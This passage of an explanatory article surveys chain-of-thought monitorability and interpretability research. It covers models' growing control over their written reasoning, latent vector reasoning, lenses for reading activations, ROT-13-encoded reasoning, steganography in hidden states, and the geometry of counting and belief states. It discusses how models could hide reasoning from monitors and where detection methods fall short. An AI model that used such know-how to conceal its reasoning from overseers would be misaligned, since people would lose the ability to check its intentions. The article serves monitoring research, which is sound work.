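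Mowshowitz thinks Astra's general capabilities would have predicted a horizon of five to nine minutes, and he calls the unexplained remainder "dark matter". The post by draganover makes this comparison more formally, according to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026). An AI model wrote that summary for an unattended website, so it deserves some caution. On one benchmark, Astra landed about 6.6 standard deviations above a line fitted to the models before it. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, landed about 8 above on another benchmark. OpenAI included Astra when fitting its own line, which makes Astra look closer to the trend. The same summary gives an estimate of 25 minutes for an internal OpenAI model, with a range of 15 to 50, so the horizons themselves are still quite uncertain.

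A jump of that size suggests that something besides perplexity changed. Looping is an obvious possible cause, and Pachocki's bound doesn't rule it out. Doubling a model's depth could more than double its horizon, because the horizon is measured in a student's minutes, which needn't rise in proportion to layer steps. Going from 60 to 120 consecutive steps, for example, would bring a problem that needs 100 within reach. Contamination or a change in the training data could also produce the excess. The decline isn't limited to OpenAI, since 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind acknowledged lower monitorability in Gemini 4 Argon than in its earlier models.

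Mowshowitz regards OpenAI's explanation as the worst case. A developer can remove a loop from a model's design, but if monitorability falls simply because models get smarter, no developer can preserve it without slowing down.

### Control over the written reasoning

A model that can solve a problem without written steps may still write its reasoning out. To hide its reasoning, it would also have to keep particular things out of the text, and for a while there was good evidence that models couldn't do this. In March 2026, OpenAI released CoT-Control, a test set of over 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark in science, general knowledge, coding or tool use with one instruction about the chain of thought, such as to reason only in lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords, or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of reasoning texts that follow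 their instruction.

OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, which scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models generally understood the instruction, and many wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to follow it but still didn't follow it. Telling a model that someone was monitoring its reasoning raised its score only slightly. Automatically optimised prompts could raise scores on the instructions they were tuned for, but the improvement carried over poorly to new instructions.

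Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but control fell with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning, which was reassuring. In OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, a small open model trained on maths, the score dropped by more than a factor of ten during training. OpenAI cautioned that testing whether a model can follow a harmless instruction about its reasoning is only a stand-in for testing whether it can hide a bad intention. The researchers also didn't know why scores were low or whether they would stay low.

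The scores later rose. Mowshowitz quotes figures from Astra's system card for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. These figures can be compared with one another, but not directly with the March scores, which cover reasoning of all lengths. Mowshowitz thinks they understate the change, because Astra can also fit its reasoning into fewer tokens.

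The effect of reinforcement learning also seems to have reversed. In line with OpenAI's November study, Korbak said that control increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. The maths-only training of a small model may have been a poor guide. Pachocki's point about supervised messages suggests one way control could increase. A model that learns to word its messages carefully for people and tools may carry the habit into reasoning that it mixes with those messages. Korbak also found that, across a few generations of models, control correlates strongly with the ability to work without a chain of thought, so the two may share a cause.

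It seems that long and difficult reasoning still shows in what a model writes, although the amount that can go unwritten has grown quickly. In AISI's December results, as 凤凰网科技 reports them, recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had told the models explicitly what to omit, and it gave no figures for how often they do so in ordinary use. When OpenAI gave Astra an extra maths problem to solve alongside its main task, a monitor that read everything and was looking for irrelevant maths detected it every time. Mowshowitz considers this a demanding test for Astra, since hard maths is about the worst thing to attempt without written steps and the monitor had been told what to look for. OpenAI also reported no sign that Astra can hide reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated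 text.

This is why OpenAI has become more interested in activations. In the system card, it named activation monitoring as one alternative it was investigating, and Pachocki sees great value in combining it with monitoring written reasoning. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted in September that, within a year, monitoring a model's internals would work at least as well as reading its chain of thought. Greenblatt replied that he didn't expect strong, working methods that soon, but that internal methods might still be better by then if the chain of thought had lost nearly all its value. Outsiders can't test either prediction on Astra because its weights are private, but they can record every vector in an open looped model and try to interpret it.

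## Models that reason in vectors, and attempts to read them

Open models that reason in vectors mostly follow one of two designs. One is the looped transformer, the design Astra reportedly uses. The other is continuous thought, in which a vector passes through every layer and then becomes the model's next input in place of a word. Researchers have looked inside both kinds of model for reasoning steps that don't appear in the text.

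### How continuous thought works

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues developed the best-known version, Coconut, at Meta and described it in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). Suppose a crossword takes 10 minutes, a sudoku takes 5, and the model has to calculate how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take.

1. The model reads the question and then a marker that switches it to vector mode.
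2. Its layers produce a final vector at the marker's position. An ordinary model would now turn this vector into token scores and pick a word.
3. The program skips that conversion and feeds the vector straight back in as the next input.
4. All the layers run again. They can draw on the question and on any earlier vectors, and they produce another final vector.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, six in the main experiments, a second marker switches the model back to words and it writes "70".

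The model feeds the whole vector back to its first layer, whereas an ordinary transformer feeds back only the chosen token. Hao and colleagues mainly used GPT-2, a small model with 12 layers, so feeding back six vectors adds 72 consecutive layer steps without adding any reasoning to the text.

The model learns to reason in vectors from written solutions. Training starts with ordinary step-by-step text, then replaces the first written step with vectors, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remain. The trained model reached 34.1% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 16.5% for a model trained to answer at once and 42.9% for one that wrote its reasoning out. Accuracy fell to 14.4% when Hao and colleagues skipped the gradual replacement. The staged training helped even without vectors, giving 21.6% accuracy. In a larger model, Llama 3-8B, continuous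 thought added only 1.4 points.

### The logit lens

The usual way to look for words in such vectors is the logit lens, the tool that Brauer and colleagues used to read numbers at filler positions. It relies on the model's output matrix W, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. For a vector h from any layer, the lens computes

scores = W × normalise(h)

For example, a vocabulary might have three tokens, with the rows (1, 0) for "seven", (0, 1) for "eight" and (−1, 0) for "the". Ignoring the normalising step, the vector (2, 1) gives them scores of 2, 1 and −2, which convert to probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%. "Seven" is the most probable token, even though the model may never write it.

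The lens works, when it does, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) explains that the lens shows what the model would output if the later layers added nothing. A variant called the tuned lens uses a trained correction for each layer. It predicts the final output better, but its readings partly reflect what the vector will become after the later layers process it.

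### Finding the arithmetic

Hao and colleagues decoded a first continuous thought and found intermediate values of the calculation in it. They also argued that on logic puzzles that require finding a path through a web of "every X is a Y" statements, the vectors hold several possible next steps at once, and the model searches them in parallel.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested this by cutting the vector phase short. On the logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer even with no vectors. Those answers therefore can't depend on a search carried out in the vectors, though the model may do some searching while it reads the question. They then trained models that could answer immediately, after reasoning in words, or after reasoning in vectors, so that all three modes had the same training. On the logic puzzles, the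 advantage of vectors over immediate answers nearly disappeared. On arithmetic, it was at most 5.9 points, and in two of the four models the vectors slightly reduced accuracy.

Models trained only to use vectors did need at least some of them for arithmetic, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked in the vectors for the intermediate steps. They studied Coconut and CODI, a related method that trains one model to reason in both words and vectors and aligns the two. For the puzzle question above, the lens applied to a Coconut model showed the numbers of the textbook solution in order. The top tokens of the first vector included 3 and 10, and the top token of the second was 30. Then 5 and 8 appeared together, followed by 40 and finally 70.

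Their automated search counted a solution as found if each result was among a vector's top ten tokens and the numbers used to compute it appeared earlier, either in another vector or in the question. The search found solutions for 93% of the problems the smaller Coconut model answered correctly, and for 65–71% of those the other three models answered correctly. It found solutions borrowed from unrelated problems only 2–8% of the time, so chance matches were uncommon. When numbers from the question no longer counted, the three lower rates fell to 8–17%, because those models' vectors mostly held results and not the numbers used to compute them.

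This search needs the correct solution in advance, which a monitor wouldn't have, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe built a second method that picks a candidate step and tests it by editing the question. If a vector holds 30 because the model multiplied 10 by 3, changing 3 crosswords to 4 in the question should change the 30 to 40. The method recovered a full chain of reasoning for 93% of the smaller Coconut model's correct answers when at least one of three such edits per step had to succeed, and for 67% when all three had to. It found chains much less often for wrong answers, which is a problem for monitoring because mistakes are often what a monitor most needs to explain.

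### Does the model use what the lens finds?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the models use the chains they recovered. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) make that claim in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* about larger models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters and again six vectors each. They found that a linear map could convert the vectors into close matches for the activations the models produce when they write out the same steps. When they passed the vectors through the output matrix, the top token was correct 38% of the time.

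Their interventions are less convincing. Removing all six vectors changed only 10.7% of answers, so the model usually reached the same answer from the question alone. Moving a complete set of vectors from one problem into another changed 2.5% of answers, compared with 95% when written reasoning was moved. Chang and colleagues point out that the vectors did better on a separate measure of whether the shift went towards the donor problem's answer, but a plan that changes so few answers has little control over them. Small edits to a single early vector changed more answers, up to 24.1%. The most effective edit moved the vector in the direction that made the correct answer more likely. This shows that the vector can influence the output, but not that the model normally uses it to reason.

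For one of their geometric results, Chang and colleagues trained a small network to give each vector a score that falls as the model approaches its answer. The score fell at every step in 99.0% of cases, which they interpret as an orderly descent towards a solution. This interpretation also needs care, because they had trained the network to produce falling scores, and it could do that by telling early vectors from late ones, whatever the vectors contained.

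### Looking inside a loop

The first attempts to read the reasoning of a looped transformer were unsuccessful. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined Huginn, an open 3.5-billion-parameter model that runs a block of four layers repeatedly. The researchers gave it short sums such as 2 × 3 + 1 and required an immediate answer. If the model worked in steps, the intermediate result, 6, should have become prominent in its vectors some passes before the answer, 7. On the 67 suitable problems that Huginn answered correctly, the intermediate result and the answer became prominent together in the early passes.

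The results also depended heavily on which lens was used. Lu and colleagues compared the logit lens with the coda lens, which first sends the vector through the two layers that Huginn uses to finish its output. After the fourth layer of the block, the logit lens returned words like "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens returned digits from the same vector. After the first layer, only the logit lens returned digits. They concluded that a lens has to be checked separately for each layer, and that some hidden reasoning might be too subtle for either lens. Huginn may also have done little hidden reasoning, because it solved only 19% of these sums. On GSM8K, going from 4 passes to 32 raised its accuracy from 3.1% to only 4.9%, compared with at least 24.9% with written reasoning.

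A newer method gives more hope that these vectors can be read. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) measured how a tiny change to the vector at one layer alters the vector at a later one, and averaged this over 1,000 texts. The resulting matrix, the lens, translates early vectors into the form they would have later, which the output matrix can convert into words. Wang and Reid tested the lens with a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", which never uses the word "Italy". In Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times, the lens recovered "Italy" from the middle of a loop. Huginn's vectors were readable too.

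However, the lens works only over a short range. In Huginn it works across about two passes through the block, and in Ouro it can't cross from one loop to the next. Ouro's training makes the vector at the end of every loop readable as text, and the next loop re-encodes it in a different form. Wang and Reid first aimed their lens at Ouro's final layer, and it returned only punctuation for the first three loops. Lenses aimed at the end of each loop found meaningful content from the second loop onwards, so a failed reading is poor evidence that a looped model has no hidden reasoning. Wang and Reid recovered concepts, though, which are easier to read than the step-by-step arithmetic that Lu and colleagues had looked for.

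### Copied, mixed or computed

Suppose a model is told that Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13, and a probe reads 60 from its vectors. The model may have added the numbers. Or it may have kept only traces of both 30s, and the probe added them. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) tried to distinguish these cases using minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in a single token.

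An ordinary probe can easily miss information that a vector contains. Shalev Merin made ten copies of each question that differed only in the last digit of one number, recorded the vector at the end of each prompt, and subtracted the average of the ten from each. Anything left over had to come from that digit. In the looped model Ouro-1.4B, a minimal-pair probe, trained on these differences, identified the digit 92–97% of the time. An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, was right 15–23% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The minimal-pair probe could also identify an irrelevant colour word almost perfectly, so finding a number in a vector is weak evidence that the model calculated it.

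To rule out copying, Shalev Merin worked out how well a probe could predict the total from copies of the two numbers alone, and counted only accuracy above that level. Mixing is harder to rule out, because a generic blend of two numbers in a vector can let a probe read both their sum and their difference. The test for mixing is to change the operation, for example by writing that someone "took" stickers from Maya instead of giving her more. The problem then needs a subtraction, and a value that the model really computes should change accordingly. To see whether the model uses the value, Shalev Merin replaced only the part of the vector that encodes it with the same part from another problem.

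That last test works on a standard model, Qwen2.5-7B. When asked for the capital of the country that a given city is in, the model has to identify the country without writing it. At the city's name, replacing the part of the vector that represents the country with another country's changed the answer to that other country's capital in 79% of cases. At the end of the prompt, the country could be identified with a simple readout 92–100% of the time from layer 12 onwards, yet replacing the entire vector there had no effect on the answer through layer 20. No probe could have shown that the model was using the information about the country at the city's name but not in those layers at the end of the prompt.

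The looped model, Ouro-1.4B, gave a much weaker result. Just before it wrote the last digit of its answer, its vectors contained a signal that tracked the operation, beyond what copying or generic mixing would explain. But the signal made up less than 1% of the variation that remained after removing the copies and the answer. It would also look the same if the model had found the answer first and the 13 had then been added back. Replacing the signal changed the answer in 4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement and 91% for replacing the part that encodes the answer. Shalev Merin leaves open whether the model uses the signal.

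### Reasoning in a cipher

The logit lens has had clearer success with reasoning that is written down but disguised. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its chain of thought in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Albany" becomes "Nyonal". They asked it 50 questions, such as what the capital is of the state where a certain president was born, and it answered 72% correctly.

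ROT-13 is easy to decode once recognised, so Fang and Marks tried to recover the reasoning without using the cipher. They applied the logit lens at every token. In the middle and later layers, most clearly around layer 58, its output favoured the English word that the model was about to write in code. They kept the confident readings, removed repeats and had a small language model turn the fragments into sentences. For a question about the president in 1905, the raw fragments included "capital Albany" and "Roosevelt was indeed born New York City". A larger model graded each reconstruction against the real reasoning and found a substantial match. The 50 questions are so alike that the small model could have guessed some of the wording, so Fang and Marks also graded transcripts from the wrong questions to allow for this.

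### What makes a vector readable

Most of these methods depend on the model's vectors staying close to the vectors of tokens in its vocabulary. Chang and colleagues explain that many models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores, so picking a word amounts to finding the token whose vector is closest in direction to the model's output vector. If the output vector lies close to a token's vector, feeding it back is almost the same as writing the word and reading it again. Chang and colleagues found that continuous thought worked considerably better in models with a shared matrix.

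Training probably keeps the vectors close to English. Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their success in reading the vectors may be a product of this. The cipher model also learned from translations of its own English reasoning, through light training that may have left most of its English-based activations intact. Fang and Marks expect that a code that emerged by itself during reinforcement learning could be more complex and harder to map onto English. Even Coconut's training only requires a vector to help predict what comes next, whether or not it represents the words it replaced. *Steganography via internal activations is already possible in small language models* reports that small models trained jointly with a decoder carried a message in their final hidden states.

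The researchers also knew what they were looking for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested their second method on 460 arithmetic problems, chosen so that every number was different and fitted in one token. The minimal-pair probe needs all ten versions of a question, so it can show that a digit is present but can't decode a new prompt. A monitor on a deployed model usually gets only one version of each prompt. Fang and Marks also measured the angle between the model's activations and a direction for a particular concept, such as "Sally Ride". The two aligned most closely where the coded text was about her, but someone has to choose the concept first.

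All of these methods require access to a model's weights, or at least its activations, which only the developer can grant for a closed model. None of the experiments tested whether these methods could distinguish concealed reasoning from ordinary computation. Researchers had trained the models to calculate in vectors or write in code, but had not trained any of them to defeat the lens.

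## How Claude counts characters on a curved line

Researchers use the lenses in the previous section to look for words inside vectors. But some quantities that a model computes don't correspond neatly to any word, so researchers have to find them by the shape of their representations. In the most detailed example, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, breaks lines in fixed-width text.

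Emails, source code and court rulings often limit each line to a set number of characters. A person can see when a line is full, but a language model receives a sequence of token numbers with no lengths attached. To continue the text correctly, it has to work out how wide the earlier lines were, how many characters the current line already has, and whether the next word fits in the remaining space. In one test prompt, the limit is 50 characters and the last line so far, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so Haiku starts a new line. When the prompt describes element 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits, so Haiku writes it on the same line.

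The prompt doesn't state the line-width limit, and Haiku never writes a count. The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and added new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

### A count laid out along a curve

To find how Claude represents the character count, Gurnee and colleagues labelled every token with the number of characters since the last line break. They then averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with the same label, which gave one average vector for each count from 1 to 150. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which points vary most, and six of these directions accounted for 95% of the variation among the averages. Joined in order, the 150 points form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first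 three directions.

Researchers call a curve or surface like this a feature manifold, because a point's position on it represents a value. The count curve has an intrinsic dimension of one, but a flat space needs about six dimensions to contain it.

A linear probe would not have revealed the curve. One trained to predict the count after layer 1 reached an R² of 0.985, so its predictions accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the count. A probe can be this accurate even if the model doesn't store the count along a straight line, because it can read the value from one direction while the points bend away in others.

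A model can make neighbouring counts easier to tell apart by placing them on a curve instead of a straight line. If it stored the count as the length of a vector in one fixed direction, with neighbouring counts far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale each vector to a standard length before a layer processes it, which leaves only its direction. After rescaling, the points on any straight line spread over at most 180 degrees, or 1.2 degrees per count for 150 counts. A full circle gives each count 2.4 degrees, and a curve that winds through six dimensions can keep neighbours even further apart.

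The model could instead give every count its own perpendicular direction. That would separate the counts, but it would use up 150 dimensions, and 42 would be no more like 43 than like 140. A slightly wrong estimate would be as bad as a very wrong one. The curve is a compromise between these extremes. Haiku's count is approximate, and probes trained to pick out the exact number were typically off by about five characters.

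### How the model builds and compares counts

In the first layer, several attention heads each contribute something close to a straight line, and these contributions add up to a curve. Each head in effect multiplies the number of tokens since the last line break by about four, the average number of characters in a token, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Five of these heads predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

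The model must then compare the count with the line width, which it stores on a second curve at the line-break tokens. An attention head does this by multiplying the current token's vector by one matrix and each earlier token's vector by another, then taking the dot product of the two results. It copies the most information from the tokens with the largest dot products. For vectors of length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

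In a made-up two-dimensional example, counts and widths both sit on a circle at 2 degrees per character, so a count of 45 is at 90 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. If a head turns all the counts forward by 10 degrees, 45 lines up with 50 and their dot product is 1. A count of 75 also lines up with a width of 80, so the same head detects "five characters left" on lines of any width. This wouldn't work with plain numbers on a straight line, because multiplying count by width gives 2,250 in the first case and 6,000 in the second, and you can't tell from either product that five characters remain.

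With the circle, however, the dot product stays high over a wide range of positions. It is still 0.87 with 20 characters left on the 50-character line. Bends in additional dimensions make it fall faster.

Haiku has heads that do this, which the researchers call boundary heads. In the archival version of the study, Gurnee and colleagues report that the directions for counts and widths align only weakly in the residual stream, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. After a boundary head's two matrices transform these directions, they found a cosine of nearly 1 between each width and a count slightly below it. A random head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

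One boundary head isn't enough to determine how many characters are left, because its output can be nearly the same with 5 left as with 17. Haiku uses sets of about three heads, each with a different offset. Their combined output traces another curve, which represents the number of characters remaining, and two directions account for 92% of its variation. This happens about a third of the way through the network.

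The last step comes at about 90% of the network's depth, where Haiku represents the characters remaining and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular directions. With the space left on a horizontal axis and the length of the word on a vertical one, "aluminum" is at (8, 10), above the diagonal, and "tin" is at (8, 5), below it. A straight boundary can therefore separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary of this kind in three dimensions predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. Some of its errors occur because Haiku predicts the wrong next word.

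### Testing whether the model uses the curve

This structure could be a by-product that later layers never use, like the information the probes may have detected on filler tokens. Gurnee and colleagues ran three kinds of test to check whether later layers use it.

In the ablation test, the researchers deleted the count's directions from the activations at one early layer and, for comparison, deleted the same number of random directions. Deleting the count's directions made Haiku's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break and barely changed them otherwise. So Haiku uses something in these directions to predict line breaks, and the directions don't seem to matter much for the rest of the text. But deletion can't show that the position along the curve is what matters.

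For that, they edited the count. In the aluminum prompt, they subtracted the average vector for 42 and added the average for some other count c:

new activation = old activation − average for 42 + average for c

They made this change at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers, adjusting the earlier token's count to match. Editing only the six directions was enough to switch Haiku between breaking the line and writing the word. Similar edits to the count of characters remaining also worked. Different values of c produced different decisions from the same text, so damage alone can't explain the effect. The averages may still include other quantities that rise with the character count, such as the number of words in the line, and this test can't separate those from characters.

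The third test used the explanation to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads normally look from one line break back to the previous one. In listings of changes to computer code, the same heads look at the symbol "@@", which marks where a section begins. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads looked at it too, and Haiku stopped predicting the line break. The symbol also misled the model when it was asked directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

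To check whether any odd insertion would have this effect, the researchers tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly code symbols, and pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to lower it more. This is good evidence that Haiku depends on these particular heads and doesn't have a complete backup method of counting.

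### The same curve in open models

Haiku's weights are private, but others have since found similar curves in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the measurements on text with 150-character lines. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe read the count best at layer 5, where it reached an R² of 0.79 and three directions held 97% of the variation. GPT-2's best R² was 0.36, and models in the GPT-2 family placed only 12–20% of line breaks correctly. The shape therefore seems clearer in models that can do the task, although T-Tech's evidence is correlational.

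Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, intervened on the same Llama model. Deleting the three main directions at layer 5 raised its average error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters on lines 150 characters wide, while deleting three random directions had no effect. But their other results suggest that the neat helix is only part of the mechanism. They used probes to find three directions in which the curve comes close to an ideal helix, and deleting those did little harm at widths up to 150. Copying in a cleaner helix from a model that breaks lines better reduced the original model's error only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters.

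They also trained the model to make its helix more regular, without showing it the correct line breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the correct breaks. Training it to make the count easier to read along one direction, with no helix, reduced the error to 7.9. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better count, and the curved shape added a little.

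The same mechanism appears in other tasks. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, studied Llama-3.1-70B as it wrote sentences of a required length. At layer 18, they found three heads that compare the current position with the target, again by aligning two curves. They then ran probes built from these heads' outputs over 10,000 unlabelled text samples. The examples with the strongest responses included the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. The geometry of a hidden computation that researchers already understand can therefore help them find others they didn't think to look for.

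### Steering along a curve

The edits to Haiku's count always moved from one average on the curve to another, so they didn't test what happens between them. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared two routes between such averages. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer. The seven averages form a loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday.

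The researchers replaced the model's activation with points along a path from one day to another. When the path followed the loop, the model's most likely answer moved through the days in order. When the path was a straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. Over four tasks (days, months, letters and ages), outputs from the curved path were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's normal outputs than those from the straight line.

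In the ages task, the distance between two activations along the curve had a 0.999 correlation with the distance between the corresponding outputs along a second curve, which was fitted to the outputs. The straight-line distance between the activations had a correlation of only 0.36.

These results support the idea that the shape affects behaviour, but the forward test is easier to pass than it looks. The researchers fitted their curve through the averages for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, so a path along it should produce those days in turn. Their reverse test is more demanding. They chose a natural sequence of outputs, searched for activations that would produce it, and checked whether the resulting path followed the curve. For days of the week, the match had an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, it was only 0.47, compared with 0.24.

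Layer 28 is also near the end of this 32-layer model, and the activations there represent the answer the model is about to give. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they steered only outputs, not intermediate values. Intermediate values matter most for hidden reasoning, and the edits to Haiku's count are better evidence about them.

### Finding a count is easier than finding a secret

Line breaking is a clear case of unwritten reasoning. In one forward pass, Haiku estimates two quantities, compares them and checks the result against a word it hasn't written yet. The interventions show that this computation happens and that it leaves a measurable shape, so line breaking meets the first two of the four requirements for a geometric detector.

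The curve doesn't meet the requirement of being specific to concealment, because Haiku wasn't concealing anything. Gurnee and colleagues also show that rippled curves arise whenever many points, each similar to its neighbours, have to share a few dimensions. Other researchers have found them for colours, years and dates. Such a curve suggests that a model is representing an ordered quantity, but it gives no reason to suspect concealment. Its curvature also differs from the curvature of a trajectory, which a later attempt to detect deception relied on.

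The fourth requirement, that the shape survive pressure to lose it, remains untested. Training rewards accurate character counting, and Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the mechanism is so clear because the model does the task so well. A model that reasons about something rare, or that training has rewarded for evading a detector, might represent its reasoning much less clearly.

The researchers also started out able to calculate the true count for every token and sort the activations by it. Even so, their first attempt, which used probes and patching, "turned out poorly" by their own account. They hadn't yet separated the count from the width, didn't expect the width to appear only at line breaks, and were looking for values along a single direction. They made progress with a dictionary of 10 million features, learned by a separate tool that wasn't set up to look for line breaks, and a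 graph of how those features influenced one another. They still found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and needed specially made text to tell them apart.

Automation might reduce this work. The interpretability company Goodfire has a method that groups features by how they occur together and then looks for a curve or surface in each group, so nobody has to name the variable first. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* reports that the method found several such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B. But someone still has to work out what each shape represents and how the model uses it. Automatic labels aren't yet reliable enough for that, since T-Tech found that plausible descriptions of individual features often missed their role in counting.

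A character count is also unusually easy to check, because it runs from 1 to 150 and eventually affects where the line breaks. The belief states in the next case, by contrast, can differ without changing the next word. An intention to mislead has no obvious scale, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether more abstract behaviour, such as flattery or persuasion, has a geometry that researchers could recover in this way.

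## Belief states: internal distinctions that the next word does not show

A model might hold information that, unlike Haiku's character count, makes no difference to the next word and only matters later. Until then, an observer would learn nothing about it from the output, even with the model's full list of next-token probabilities.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for information like this in small transformers they had trained on artificial sequences. Each sequence came from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and outputs a symbol at every step. These hidden states are part of the process, not the network. Someone who sees only the symbols but knows the process's rules can calculate how probable each hidden state is. This list of probabilities is called a belief state, a term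 that does not imply that a network believes things in the ordinary sense.

### Updating a belief by hand

One process in the paper repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. Its first state, Zero, always outputs 0 and leads to One. One always outputs 1 and leads to Random, which outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and leads back to Zero. Suppose a reader joins partway through and gives each state a probability of 1/3. After each symbol, Bayes' rule gives

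new probability of state j = (sum over all states i of: old probability of i × chance that i outputs this symbol and leads to j) / (overall chance of this symbol)

Suppose the first symbol is 0. The process can't have been in One, which never outputs 0. If it was in Zero, it was certain to output 0 and is now in One. This case has probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. If it was in Random, it had an even chance of outputting 0 and is now in Zero. This case has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The two probabilities add up to 1/2, and dividing each by that total gives 2/3 for One and 1/3 for Zero. If the next symbol is 1, the process must have been in One, so the reader now knows that it is in Random.

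A reader who sees 1 and then 0 ends up with a different belief.

| Symbols so far | Zero | One | Random | Chance that the next symbol is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

All three beliefs give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for the one after it. A network that kept only what it needed for its next output could treat the three beliefs as identical.

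### A fractal in the activations

The main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three letters, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state 90% of the time and moves to each of the other two 5% of the time. It then outputs the letter that matches its new state 85% of the time and each of the other letters 7.5% of the time. An observer who starts out considering the three states equally likely and sees an A should assign them probabilities of 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. If the next letter is B, those probabilities should change to about 36%, 59% and 5%.

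Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre for complete ignorance. Every new letter squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted copy near that letter's corner. The next letter squeezes that copy again, so the beliefs a reader can reach form a fractal, with clusters made of smaller clusters.

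The network had four layers and activations of 64 numbers, and it learned only to predict the next letter. Shai and colleagues ran every possible input through it and labelled each activation with the belief that an ideal observer would hold at that point. They then fitted a linear map:

belief ≈ W × activation + c

The map works like a linear probe, but it returns three probabilities instead of a single score. When they plotted its output for last-layer activations, the fractal appeared. The mean squared error was 0.0004, or a typical error of roughly 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

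A map from 64 dimensions to a flat triangle can be adjusted in so many ways that it might have produced the figure from almost any data. To rule this out, the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the data and found that it still worked on the other 80%. They also shuffled the beliefs, so that each activation was paired with the wrong belief but the beliefs together still formed the fractal. A map fitted to these pairs sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. The figure was blurred early in training and sharpened as the network's predictions improved.

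This is good evidence that the beliefs can be read from the activations. But in Mess3 each belief implies different odds for the next letter, so anyone with the network's output probabilities could work out the belief without examining the activations.

### Different beliefs with the same next symbol

Shai and colleagues therefore trained a second network on a process called Random-Random-XOR, which repeatedly outputs two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Suppose a reader knows that a block of three digits has just begun with a 0. The block is equally likely to continue 00 or 11. If it began with a 1, it is equally likely to continue 01 or 10. The next digit has the same odds in both cases, but the reader has different beliefs about how the whole block will continue.

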